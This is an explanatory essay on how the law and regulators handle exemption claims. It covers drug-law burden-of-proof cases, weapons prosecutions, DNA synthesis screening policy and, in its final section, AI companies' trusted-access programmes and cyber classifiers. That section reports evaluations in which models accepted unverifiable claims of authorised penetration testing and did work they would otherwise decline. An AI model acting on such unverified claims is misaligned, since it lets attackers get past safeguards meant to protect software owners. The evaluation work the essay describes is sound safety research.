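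Evidence about purpose is much better at exposing a buyer who orders too much at once than one who orders small amounts over time. If Karni had ordered six switches for a hospital with a working lithotripter, the quantity and the end user would have looked right. Only a call to the hospital, or tracking after delivery, might have shown that the order was false. Sellers can also help buyers conceal a purpose, for instance by labelling a drug "not for human consumption".

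Some uses take place where officials are reluctant to look. The Volstead Act let people make "non-intoxicating" cider and fruit juice for use at home. Courts disagreed about whether "non-intoxicating" meant less than 0.5% alcohol, the limit that applied elsewhere, or whether a jury should decide if a drink was intoxicating. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to settle the question, and by 1931 it had largely stopped interfering with home winemaking. Proper enforcement would have meant searching private houses, which the Commission thought would cause too much resentment.

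Lawmakers can reduce the need to prove purpose by basing the offence on something easier to observe. Fox News reported that prosecutors had to prove only that Karni exported the switches without a licence, not that he knew anyone would use them in a weapon. Sending them to Pakistan without a licence was illegal even if they were for treating kidney stones. Such cases are much easier to prove, but a Pakistani hospital that needs six switches must wait for a licence, while a South African hospital need not.

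## How do courts decide whether an exemption applied?

Prosecutors in the Karni case did not have to prove what the switches were for. In many other cases, guilt depends on whether an exemption applied. The evidence may not settle that question, so the law needs a rule for which side loses when the court is unsure.

The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence that the exemption might apply, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. A prosecutor must normally prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but a legislature can require the defendant to produce evidence about an exemption, or even to prove that it applied. A defendant who must prove this usually has to show only that the exemption more likely than not applied.

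Suppose police find a controlled chemical in a man's garage, and he says he keeps it for research, which the law exempts. If he has the burdens of both production and persuasion, he must convince the jury that research was probably his purpose. If he has only the burden of production, his own testimony and a plausible letter may be enough, and the prosecution must then prove the story false. If he has neither, the prosecution must rule out research even if he had never mentioned it.

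A false claim of exemption therefore helps a defendant much more if he only has to raise it than if he has to prove it. But honest people can also struggle to prove an exemption. A real researcher with poor records would be most at risk of wrongful conviction if he had to persuade the jury that it applied.

### Who has to raise a drug-law exemption?

Under section 885 of the Controlled Substances Act, the main American drug law, prosecutors need not disprove any exemption in the charges or at trial. Whoever claims one bears "the burden of going forward with the evidence", also called the burden of production (GovInfo, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*).

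The act has exceptions for dentists, vets, pharmacists, scientific investigators, delivery companies, employees of drug manufacturers, and people with sick relatives or pets. Without section 885, a prosecutor might have to rule out all of them in every case against a street dealer.

Under Section 885, a court also presumes that a defendant has no registration to handle controlled drugs unless there is proof of one. In simple possession cases, a pharmacy label counts as initial evidence that the patient had a valid prescription. People who have a registration or a prescription should be able to produce these documents easily.

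A doctor's reason for prescribing is harder to document. In OpenJurist's *512 F2d 864 United States v. R Black*, a doctor asked the trial judge to acquit him because prosecutors had not shown that his prescriptions lacked a legitimate medical purpose. Prosecutors replied that under section 885 the medical exception was not at issue until he produced some evidence for it. The trial court agreed and found him guilty when he declined to offer any.

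### A powder that might have been too weak to count

In December 1986, the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, decided a similar problem in *R v Hunt*. Richard Hunt had a powder containing morphine. The ban on possession exempted preparations with no more than 0.2% morphine, and the prosecution's analyst had reported that the powder contained morphine but not how much. According to LCCSA's *R v Richard Hunt* (1986), the judges had to decide whether the prosecution had to show that the powder was outside the exemption or the defence had to show that it was inside.

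The judges decided that the prosecution had to prove the exemption did not apply, and Hunt won his appeal. This meant little extra work for the police, whose analyst had already tested the powder and could have measured its strength. A defendant often could not test the substance because the police had seized it.

The result was different in *R v Edwards* (1975), a case about selling alcohol without a licence. *Restraint on Interference with Burden of Proof* reports that the defendant had to prove he had a licence. This is fair because a licensed seller can simply show the licence, though the licensing authority could usually check its own records too.

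The judges in *Hunt* kept *Edwards*, but thought courts would very rarely find that a law placed the burden of proof on a defendant unless it contained the kind of provision *Edwards* covered. Where the wording is unclear, a court should consider the problem the law was meant to remedy, according to the summary in *Regina v Hunt (Richard)*.

In a later case, *R v Lambert*, a man with a bag of drugs said he did not know what was in it. The Misuse of Drugs Act appeared to require him to prove this. The judges thought he should only have to produce some evidence of it, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, although this view was not strictly part of the decision.

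In *Hunt* and *Edwards*, the burden of proof fell on a party who could meet it fairly easily. Finding such a party is much harder when an exemption depends on purpose, because the defendant knows the purpose but may lie about it, and the prosecution can only infer it.

### What must prosecutors prove about a doctor?

The US Supreme Court considered an exemption that depends on purpose in *Ruan v. United States* (2022, reproduced by FindLaw). Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense a controlled drug "except as authorized". A regulation authorizes prescriptions that a doctor issues for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice.

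Prosecutors accused two licensed doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of writing prescriptions outside these limits. At separate trials, judges told the juries to compare the doctors' conduct with generally accepted medical standards. Both juries convicted. Ruan received more than 20 years in prison and Kahn 25.

The Supreme Court held that once a doctor has produced evidence that a prescription was authorized, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew it was unauthorized or intended it to be, not just that it was unauthorized.

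Justice Breyer, writing for six of the nine justices, reasoned that society wants doctors to dispense drugs, so lack of authorization is what makes dispensing them wrong. He added that the severe penalties and vague regulation make it more important to convict only people who knew they were doing wrong. Section 885 did not change this, because it gives the defendant the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion.

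The government had proposed, as a compromise, that it should have to prove that the doctor had not made an objectively reasonable attempt to practise medicine. The majority rejected this because it would make guilt depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought.

The government also warned that "bad-apple doctors" would escape liability by claiming unusual beliefs about what they could prescribe. This concern is serious, since doctors' disagreements about alcohol made bad faith similarly hard to prove during Prohibition. The majority answered that prosecutors can prove knowledge from circumstances. If a doctor sold opioid prescriptions for cash without examining anyone, few jurors would believe the doctor thought this was proper treatment. The harder cases involve doctors who examined their patients and kept records but prescribed far more than most of their colleagues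 would.

Justice Alito agreed that the courts should reconsider both convictions, but objected to the majority's reasoning. He considered authorization an affirmative defence, a justification that the defendant raises against an otherwise complete charge. He complained that the majority had invented a "new hybrid" of an element and a defence, and had left lower courts to guess which other exemptions it covered. He would still have protected doctors who sincerely believed they were treating patients, even if they practised badly.

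The practical difference is who must prove the doctor's sincerity. Alito thought the doctor should have to show that it was more likely than not. Only Justice Thomas joined that part of the opinion. Section 885 gives Alito some support, since it relieves prosecutors of disproving exemptions "in any trial". But the government had accepted that it must disprove authorization beyond a reasonable doubt once a doctor raised it.

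| Exemption claimed | Who must first produce evidence | Who must persuade the court |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to sell alcohol, *Edwards* | Defendant | Defendant |
| Weak morphine preparation, *Hunt* | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Doctor's prescription, majority in *Ruan* | Doctor | Government, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Doctor's prescription, Alito in *Ruan* | Doctor | Doctor, as more likely than not |

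*Ruan* does not seem to have changed the general rule for exemptions. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously decided *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a civil pension case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cunningham v. Cornell University*. Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case* reports that the Court repeated the rule that when a law sets out exemptions apart from its prohibitions, the party raising an exemption is ordinarily responsible for establishing it. The majority in *Ruan* relied on the severe penalties and the criminal law's concern with knowledge, which most civil cases lack.

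### What happened to the doctors' convictions?

In January 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reconsidered the convictions of Ruan and his colleague John Couch. It overturned four of Ruan's convictions for unlawful dispensing and five of Couch's, and ordered a new trial on those charges. Both men had testified that they thought they were practising properly, and a jury with the right instructions might have believed them.

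The other convictions stood because they did not depend on what the doctors believed about the limits of medical practice, as FindLaw's *United States of America v. Xiulu Ruan, John Patrick Couch* explains. To convict the doctors of a drug conspiracy, the jury had already had to find that they knew the plan was unlawful. On the fraud charges, the government alleged that the doctors had falsely certified that patients had cancer and had billed nurses' appointments as if Couch had seen the patients. The doctors had also taken money from a drug company in exchange for prescribing more of its fentanyl.

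In November 2023 the same court heard the appeals of two medical directors of a Tampa pain clinic that allegedly prescribed drugs regardless of medical need. It upheld some of the convictions, overturned others and ordered a partial retrial, according to Defense Newsletter's *Duldulao* (2023). In February 2024 the Fourth Circuit overturned the convictions of Joel Smithers, a doctor charged with 861 counts related to opioid prescriptions. As Ankney explains in *Fourth Circuit Vacates Where Instructions Failed to Inform Jury That Mens Rea*, the jury instructions had not made clear that he had to know the prescriptions were unauthorized to be guilty.

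In these decisions, the judges were correcting what juries had been told, so the rulings do not show that the doctors were innocent. Estimating how many guilty doctors will go free under the new test would require figures on retrials and on cases that prosecutors now decide not to bring.

*Ruan* also did not fully settle how judges should instruct later juries. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023), Ruan and Couch asked the Supreme Court to decide whether jury instructions could replace the words "except as authorized" with the regulation's description of a proper prescription, and said that appeals courts disagreed on this. The wording could matter a great deal to a doctor who knew the prescriptions were unusual but believed they were allowed.

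### "Not for human consumption"

A ban on a named compound does not cover a slightly different molecule. The Analogue Act of 1986 therefore covers substances that have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a strictly controlled drug and a similar effect on the nervous system. Courts must treat such a substance as if it were in schedule I, the most restricted category, but only "to the extent intended for human consumption".

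This condition keeps the act from covering chemicals that laboratories and factories use for other purposes. It also gave drug sellers an obvious defence, which was to deny that their products were meant for human consumption. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that people took as recreational drugs. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", and some labels listed controlled drugs and stated that the product contained neither those drugs nor their analogues.

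The rest of his sales pitch contradicted the labels. According to the opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), reproduced by FindLaw, he sold the powders under names such as "Speed" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store paid him $15 a gram and charged its customers $30 to $70. A label that copies the act's wording may even help prosecutors, since it suggests the seller knew about the act.

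The same label could be true on a bottle sold to a chemistry laboratory, so a court has to consider it together with the marketing, the price and the customers. Congress has since amended the act so that such labelling alone cannot establish that a substance was not intended for human consumption.

A jury convicted McFadden after the judge told it that he must have intended people to consume the substances. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the government must also prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can do so in either of two ways:

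- **He knew the substance was controlled.** A courier who knows that a white powder is some kind of controlled drug is guilty even without knowing which one.
- **He knew what the substance was.** A seller who knows that a compound has a structure and effects similar to those of a controlled drug is guilty even without having heard of the Analogue Act.

The justices rejected the government's argument that it was enough to know that some law regulated the substance. They also rejected McFadden's argument that only knowledge of the compound's features would do. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the outcome but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. He pointed out that two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, are both also used recreationally, and asked readers which one was controlled. (It is hydrocodone.)

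The Court sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference. As in *Ruan*, prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as concealment or evasive answers to police. Because nobody can list every "substantially similar" compound in advance, the knowledge requirement makes such a broad law fairer by giving a defence to a person who unknowingly sells one.

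### When a ban covers almost everything

The cases so far involve people using an exemption to avoid a ban. A legislature can create the opposite problem by writing a very broad ban and relying on an exception to keep ordinary activities legal. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), such a ban led to a chemical weapons prosecution over a domestic dispute.

The United States passed a criminal law to carry out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The law defined a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) lists "any peaceful purpose" related to industry, agriculture, research, medicine or another activity among the permitted purposes. The chemical's type and quantity also had to suit the purpose, according to the text in Justia's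 *2013 US Code* (2013).

Under this definition, many household cleaners are toxic chemicals, and keeping them is lawful because the owner means to clean with them. If the owner decides to hurt a neighbour with one, they no longer have a peaceful purpose, and the cleaner becomes a chemical weapon under a literal reading of the law.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's car door handles, mailbox and front door. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

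An appeals court called the prosecution a puzzling use of federal power but upheld the conviction because Bond's conduct fitted the definition and no exception covered it. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with that result, for different reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that six of them read the law more narrowly. Because American states normally prosecute local assaults and the treaty was about chemical warfare and terrorism, these six wanted a clear sign that Congress had meant to cover purely local crimes, and they found none.

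Justice Scalia thought the law plainly covered what Bond did. In his view, the majority had rewritten it and left people unable to tell exactly what it prohibited. He and two others would have overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds. The majority's outcome was sensible, since a state could have prosecuted Bond for assault, but Scalia was right that it left the law unclear. A "purely local" crime can involve a very dangerous chemical, and the majority opinion gives no precise limit.

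Later defendants had little success using *Bond* to challenge the similar law on biological weapons. Jeff Levenderis kept ricin, a lethal toxin, and told the FBI it was ant poison. He later admitted that it was ricin and that he had thought of using it to kill his stepfather. The Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions for possessing a toxin as a weapon and for lying to the FBI, according to Justia's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015). The judges distinguished his case from Bond's because his plans for the ricin could have exposed an unknown number of residents and emergency workers to it, Courthouse News reports.

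In 2018 the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Le, who had tried to buy ricin online to use in a murder. He had used a false identity to have it delivered by post, which helped persuade the judges that the crime was not purely local, according to Justia's *United States v. Le* (2018). Under the biological weapons law, a person does not have a toxin "for use as a weapon" if it is for genuine research or another peaceful purpose, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act*. Le's intended use did not come close to fitting that exception.

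### Lies, misuse and badly drawn exemptions

Criminal law works best when someone has lied in writing or to a witness. Harris was convicted of wire fraud for obtaining plague bacteria, and Wendt's convictions for false statements stood even though judges could not agree on whether he had a right to possess a machine gun.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kousisis v. United States* strengthens this approach. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Upholds Wire Fraud Convictions, Says Economic Loss Not Required* (2025) explains that a contractor and its manager obtained millions of dollars from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising that a disadvantaged business would provide the supplies. The Court rejected their argument that fraud requires intent to cause a financial loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes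 the injury as spending money in reliance on lies, even if the victim nominally gets its money's worth.

This matters for exemption claims because a supplier of dangerous goods usually gets paid in full. If wire fraud required a financial loss, a buyer like Harris could argue that the supplier had lost nothing. Prosecutors must still show that the lie was material, meaning important enough to affect the supplier's decision. That should be easy if the supplier sells only to laboratories and the buyer falsely claimed to represent one, but it would be harder if the supplier asked for a statement of purpose and sold to everyone who filled in the form.

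The law also covers knowing misuse, but as with the police chiefs' letters, prosecutors need evidence of what the defendant knew. A guilty doctor may avoid conviction if there is no such evidence.

Courts generally cannot convict someone whose conduct falls within an exemption, even if the legislature drafted it badly. A company whose hemp gummies met the 2018 definition could admit that it meant them to intoxicate, because the gummies were not a controlled drug. The judges in *Bond* narrowed a ban that covered too much, but courts are much less willing to extend a criminal ban to something its wording permits, because people need to know in advance what is a crime. Congress can change the definition, as it did for hemp in 2025, but it cannot make earlier sales criminal.

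## How does DNA synthesis screening treat exempt sequences, customers and orders?

A company that makes DNA to order has to judge an exemption claim before it ships, knowing only what is in the order and what it can find out about the customer, whereas a court judges such a claim after the event.

Biologists who need a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a text file, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Nearly all of this trade is harmless, but the same service could provide parts of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting, as Hopkins (2026) recalls in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

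Industry groups had begun to discuss screening orders around that time, partly so that any government requirements would be well reasoned, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For years the American government offered only guidance. In April 2024 the White House published a screening framework that required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

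### From order to shipment

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sets out the framework's steps in *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. For every order, the supplier records the customer's name, institution, address and contact details. Software then compares the order with a database of known sequences. It checks both the DNA and the protein the DNA would encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

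A sequence counted as a sequence of concern if its closest match came from a regulated organism or toxin. The main list was the select agent list, which Congress had required after the Harris case. For international orders, suppliers used a list of export-controlled goods.

If the software finds no sequence of concern, the supplier can normally ship the order. If it finds one, staff look more closely at the customer. They check that the customer has a legitimate need for the DNA and belongs to a genuine institution that has legal standing and does relevant work. They also ask whether the customer will pass the DNA to anyone else and, if so, assess that person too. The supplier then ships or refuses the order, and reports suspicious orders to the authorities, usually the FBI.

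*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the American framework with an international standard, British guidance and an industry consortium's protocol. All four call for identity checks on every customer, and checks on legitimacy and intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. A computer can compare sequences for every order, which leaves staff free to investigate the few customers whose orders might be dangerous.

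The supplier also has an advantage over a shopkeeper selling chemicals because it knows exactly what it is making. But it may not know what the molecule can do, which is why the exemptions matter.

### Exempted sequences

Some of a regulated bacterium's genes make it dangerous, but many others do routine work, such as copying DNA or processing sugar. If every gene from a regulated organism triggered a full customer check, a scientist ordering one of these routine genes would get the same scrutiny as someone ordering a toxin gene.

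Under the 2024 framework, a sequence identical to one in an unregulated organism did not count as a sequence of concern. Suppliers could also identify "exempted sequences", which counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk of causing disease or poisoning. Suppliers still had to record who was ordering an exempted sequence, but they did not have to verify that the customer was legitimate.

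The framework limited what a supplier could exempt:

- The gene had to come from something other than a virus, and its function could not "reasonably be construed as contributing to pathogenicity or toxicity". The examples were genes for DNA gyrase, ribosomal RNA and hexokinase, all of which do routine work in cells.
- Suppliers could not exempt any sequence from a regulated virus. The reason is probably that viruses have few genes, and most of them help the virus to infect or multiply.
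- They could not exempt a sequence that might restore or increase the virulence of a weakened strain. The select agent rules leave some weakened strains uncontrolled, and such a sequence could undo the reason for doing so.

This exemption is hard to obtain by lying because it depends on the sequence ordered. The risk is that the supplier will exempt too many sequences. The ban on exempting viruses is precise, but "reasonably be construed" is a broad standard, and each supplier applied it using whatever software it chose. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to exempt more sequences, since checking a customer takes staff time and delays the sale.

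Nobody outside the company had to test these decisions. A supplier showed that it followed the framework by signing an attestation, which it renewed by 1 January each year. It also promised to tell federally funded customers and funding agencies within 72 hours if it stopped following the framework. A university could read the attestation but could not tell from it which sequences the supplier had exempted.

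The framework's definitions also left some people out. A "provider" was someone who made and distributed DNA as a transactional service, so a scientist who made DNA for a colleague was not a provider. Contract laboratories that did not sell DNA in this way counted as customers. Exempting collaborations avoided a lot of paperwork, but it meant relying on scientists to know whom they were helping.

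### Length and function

Short orders were the other main exception. At first, suppliers compared orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. A short sequence can resemble parts of many organisms by chance, so a low threshold produces more false alarms. The framework was due to reduce the length to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026, when suppliers were also to start looking for short pieces that the same customer could assemble into a sequence of concern. This is similar to the aggregation problem with radioactive sources.

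Also from that day, suppliers were to try to detect sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a listed organism. A list of organisms is easy to apply, but it can miss harmful sequences from other sources, much as the old hemp definition missed intoxicating relatives of delta-9 THC. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) had recommended defining sequences of concern by hazard within 18 months. It also called for the government to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to work on this with companies.

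A test based on function covers more, but suppliers need to know how to apply it. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) criticized the government in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* for not issuing the guidance it had promised. The White House replaced the whole framework about three weeks after the deadline.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered the framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days, so the policy came 15 months late. It takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit.

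Once the requirements apply, recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the organisations they pass it on to, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from "Adherent Suppliers". They must also buy benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA or RNA inside a laboratory, only from these suppliers. The health department will publish a list of the suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training organisation.

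| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Screening by a NIST-verified screener, and a place on the government's list |
| Length | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who decides what is a sequence of concern | The supplier, using official lists and software of its choice | NIST, which maintains a list and an algorithm |
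| Who reports orders | The supplier | The screener reports flagged orders, and the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop machines | Built-in screening, due in October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

The most important change is from attestation to verification. NIST will set the standards, test screeners against them, and "red-team" screeners and suppliers, trying to find their weaknesses as an adversary would, much as GAO did with sellers of radioactive sources. If NIST tests regularly, it could find out how often screening fails as well as whether it can fail.

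Putting NIST in charge of the list and the algorithm also leaves suppliers much less discretion over harmless genes. A customer should no longer get a light check from one supplier and a thorough one from another for the same sequence. But if NIST wrongly treats a sequence as harmless, every supplier will make the same mistake until NIST corrects it.

There is some evidence that NIST can do the work. EBRC reported in 2025 that an existing NIST test set had proved effective and that industry generally supported its pass and fail marks. This suggests that suppliers could accept such a test, although companies may support a test because it is easy. Money is a bigger worry, since the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

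### What the policy leaves out

Orders below 50 nucleotides fall outside the screening requirement. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening, think this will have to change. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they welcome the policy as a big step but warn that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces. They also think AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. Sentinel is working on ways to screen shorter fragments and detect AI-enabled evasion.

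Benchtop machines have a narrower exemption. In principle they are easier to control after a sale than most of the goods described so far, because a synthesiser can block a job, whereas a company that sells a fumigant cannot stop the customer from using it in the wrong building. The 2024 framework also asked manufacturers to track machines that changed hands and to restrict sales of the special chemicals the machines need to legitimate users.

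The 2026 policy permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories have good reasons to keep equipment offline, such as protecting confidential work. But an offline machine cannot send each job to a screener or receive the latest list, so security depends on how strict the conditions are and whether a user can tamper with the machine. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

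The policy's penalties apply to people who receive federal money. A violation can end a grant immediately and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally instead of leaving it to each laboratory.

The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. As in the wire fraud cases, a false statement has to be material, so the policy would make it harder for a university that wrongly certified its compliance to argue that the government would have paid anyway.

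None of this applies to a buyer without federal funding, which is the largest exemption.

### Buyers without federal money

This exemption depends on who funds the research, which has little to do with how dangerous the research is. A university laboratory on a federal grant must buy from a certified supplier, while a privately funded company can order the same sequence from any supplier. The White House drew the line here because it can attach conditions to grants without a new law. The policy says it should be carried out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that nothing in it explains how to do this or makes anyone do it.

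*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. This gives a rough idea of how many legitimate laboratories are exempt, but it is a poor measure of the danger. Many of these laboratories will buy from certified suppliers anyway, because a company that serves both exempt and non-exempt customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. But someone with bad intentions would look for suppliers that do not screen and would need to find only one.

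A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Voluntary screening has a poor record. In a test made public in 2024, MIT-led researchers found that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that effective screening should have stopped. This is a good reason not to assume that suppliers outside the policy will screen well, though it does not show how NIST-verified screeners will perform.

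In its plan for DNA security, Sentinel aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants enough "strategic ambiguity" that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The government's public list may undermine this ambiguity. Grant recipients need the list to comply, but the fewer unlisted suppliers screen their orders, the more the list helps a bad actor find one that doesn't. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove the conflict.

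### What the bills would change

Congress could require screening regardless of who pays. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also backs. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. NIST would set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing powers over biotechnology and plan how to fill the gaps.

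The bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial testing, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner article that supports the bill. A private buyer would then get the same treatment as a university.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* records that it was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". This wording refers to Congress's power over trade, which extends to companies that have never had a federal grant.

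NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them. The combined law would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST would test screeners against both known and AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

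Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for legislation, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make DNA. FAI, one of the organisers, published the letter as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to screen too, which makes some people suspicious. Hopkins also favours enforceable requirements, but lists regulatory capture as a risk, where rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to control. For instance, large suppliers might welcome standards that small ones could not afford.

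*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues the opposite, and its subtitle claims that uniform standards "thwart" capture. It reports that many companies favour a mandate, but according to a footnote, this is based on interviews with companies and scientists who had already publicly supported legislation. It also points out that several screening tools are free, but free software does not remove the cost of investigating customers, which is likely to be a greater burden for a small supplier without specialist staff.

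American law also has limited reach abroad. Hopkins thinks it could still spread screening, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive, so how far screening spreads will depend partly on the measures that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on.

### Certificates for approved researchers

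Exemptions for harmless sequences let scientists order them without checks. But some scientists have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, for example to develop a vaccine. If they have to prove that they are legitimate each time, screening is slow for them and expensive for the supplier.

SecureDNA, one of the free screening systems, uses exemption certificates, which are digital documents that let an approved researcher order controlled sequences. The biosafety officer at the researcher's institution issues the certificate, using authority granted by SecureDNA's certificate system. Each certificate specifies the organisms or sequences it covers.

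The researcher submits the certificate with the order. The synthesiser passes both to SecureDNA, whose servers check that the digital signatures trace back to a trusted authority. If the certificate is valid and covers every match in the order, the synthesiser can go ahead. Any match it does not cover still blocks the order, so approval for one virus does not help a researcher obtain another. Security researchers who analysed the system in 2025 found weaknesses in how its parts authenticated one another, and a later software version fixed the main one.

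Such a certificate is much stronger evidence than the permit Larry Wayne Harris borrowed or the paper licences GAO's investigators altered, because the institution has to approve the researcher and the material beforehand, and altering the certificate would invalidate the signature.

The method still relies on the biosafety officer's judgement. If an officer approves requests carelessly, or lists far more organisms than a project needs, the certificates will pass every technical check. The police chiefs who signed letters for machine guns could also vouch for a need that did not exist. Deliberate abuse is less likely with biosafety officers because they normally have no stake in the sale, but a small company might give the job to someone who also runs the research.

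## How do AI companies check claims of authorised security work?

A DNA supplier can compare a researcher's certificate with the sequences in an order. An AI company has nothing similar to compare when someone asks its model to find a flaw in a computer program, because the request does not show who owns the program or whether the owner has agreed. Criminals trying to break in look for the same flaws that security staff want to repair, and both may want an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real.

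Authorised security work overlaps most with criminal hacking in penetration testing, where specialists break into an organisation's systems with its permission and report how they did it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that such work deliberately imitates an attack. It differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorisation, and a model cannot work out either from the code.

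Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Approval exempts these users from safeguards that apply to everyone else.

### The safeguards for ordinary users

The main safeguard is a classifier, a program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories for this purpose. For its Fable 5 model, it tried to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. It allowed many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and meant to allow benign work, such as fixing known flaws. It knowingly blocked some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

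Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of a later model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. A probe monitors Fable 5.1's internal activity and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, so a mistaken block usually results in a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

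Under one of the rules, Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. The form of the software is a clue to who is asking, because defenders normally have their own source code, while an attacker may have only the compiled copy. The clue can mislead, since anyone can download open-source code, and a company may have a good reason to test a compiled program it bought.

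### Claims typed into a conversation

Anyone can tell a model that they are a penetration tester and that the client has agreed, without even signing a statement. The model usually has no way to verify the client's consent.

Anthropic tests how its models respond to such claims. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, one AI model probed the behaviour of another, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen measures. One measure was how far the tested model treated an unverifiable claim of permission as verified and then did something it would otherwise have declined to do. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and about as much as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic found the increase over Opus 5 worrying.

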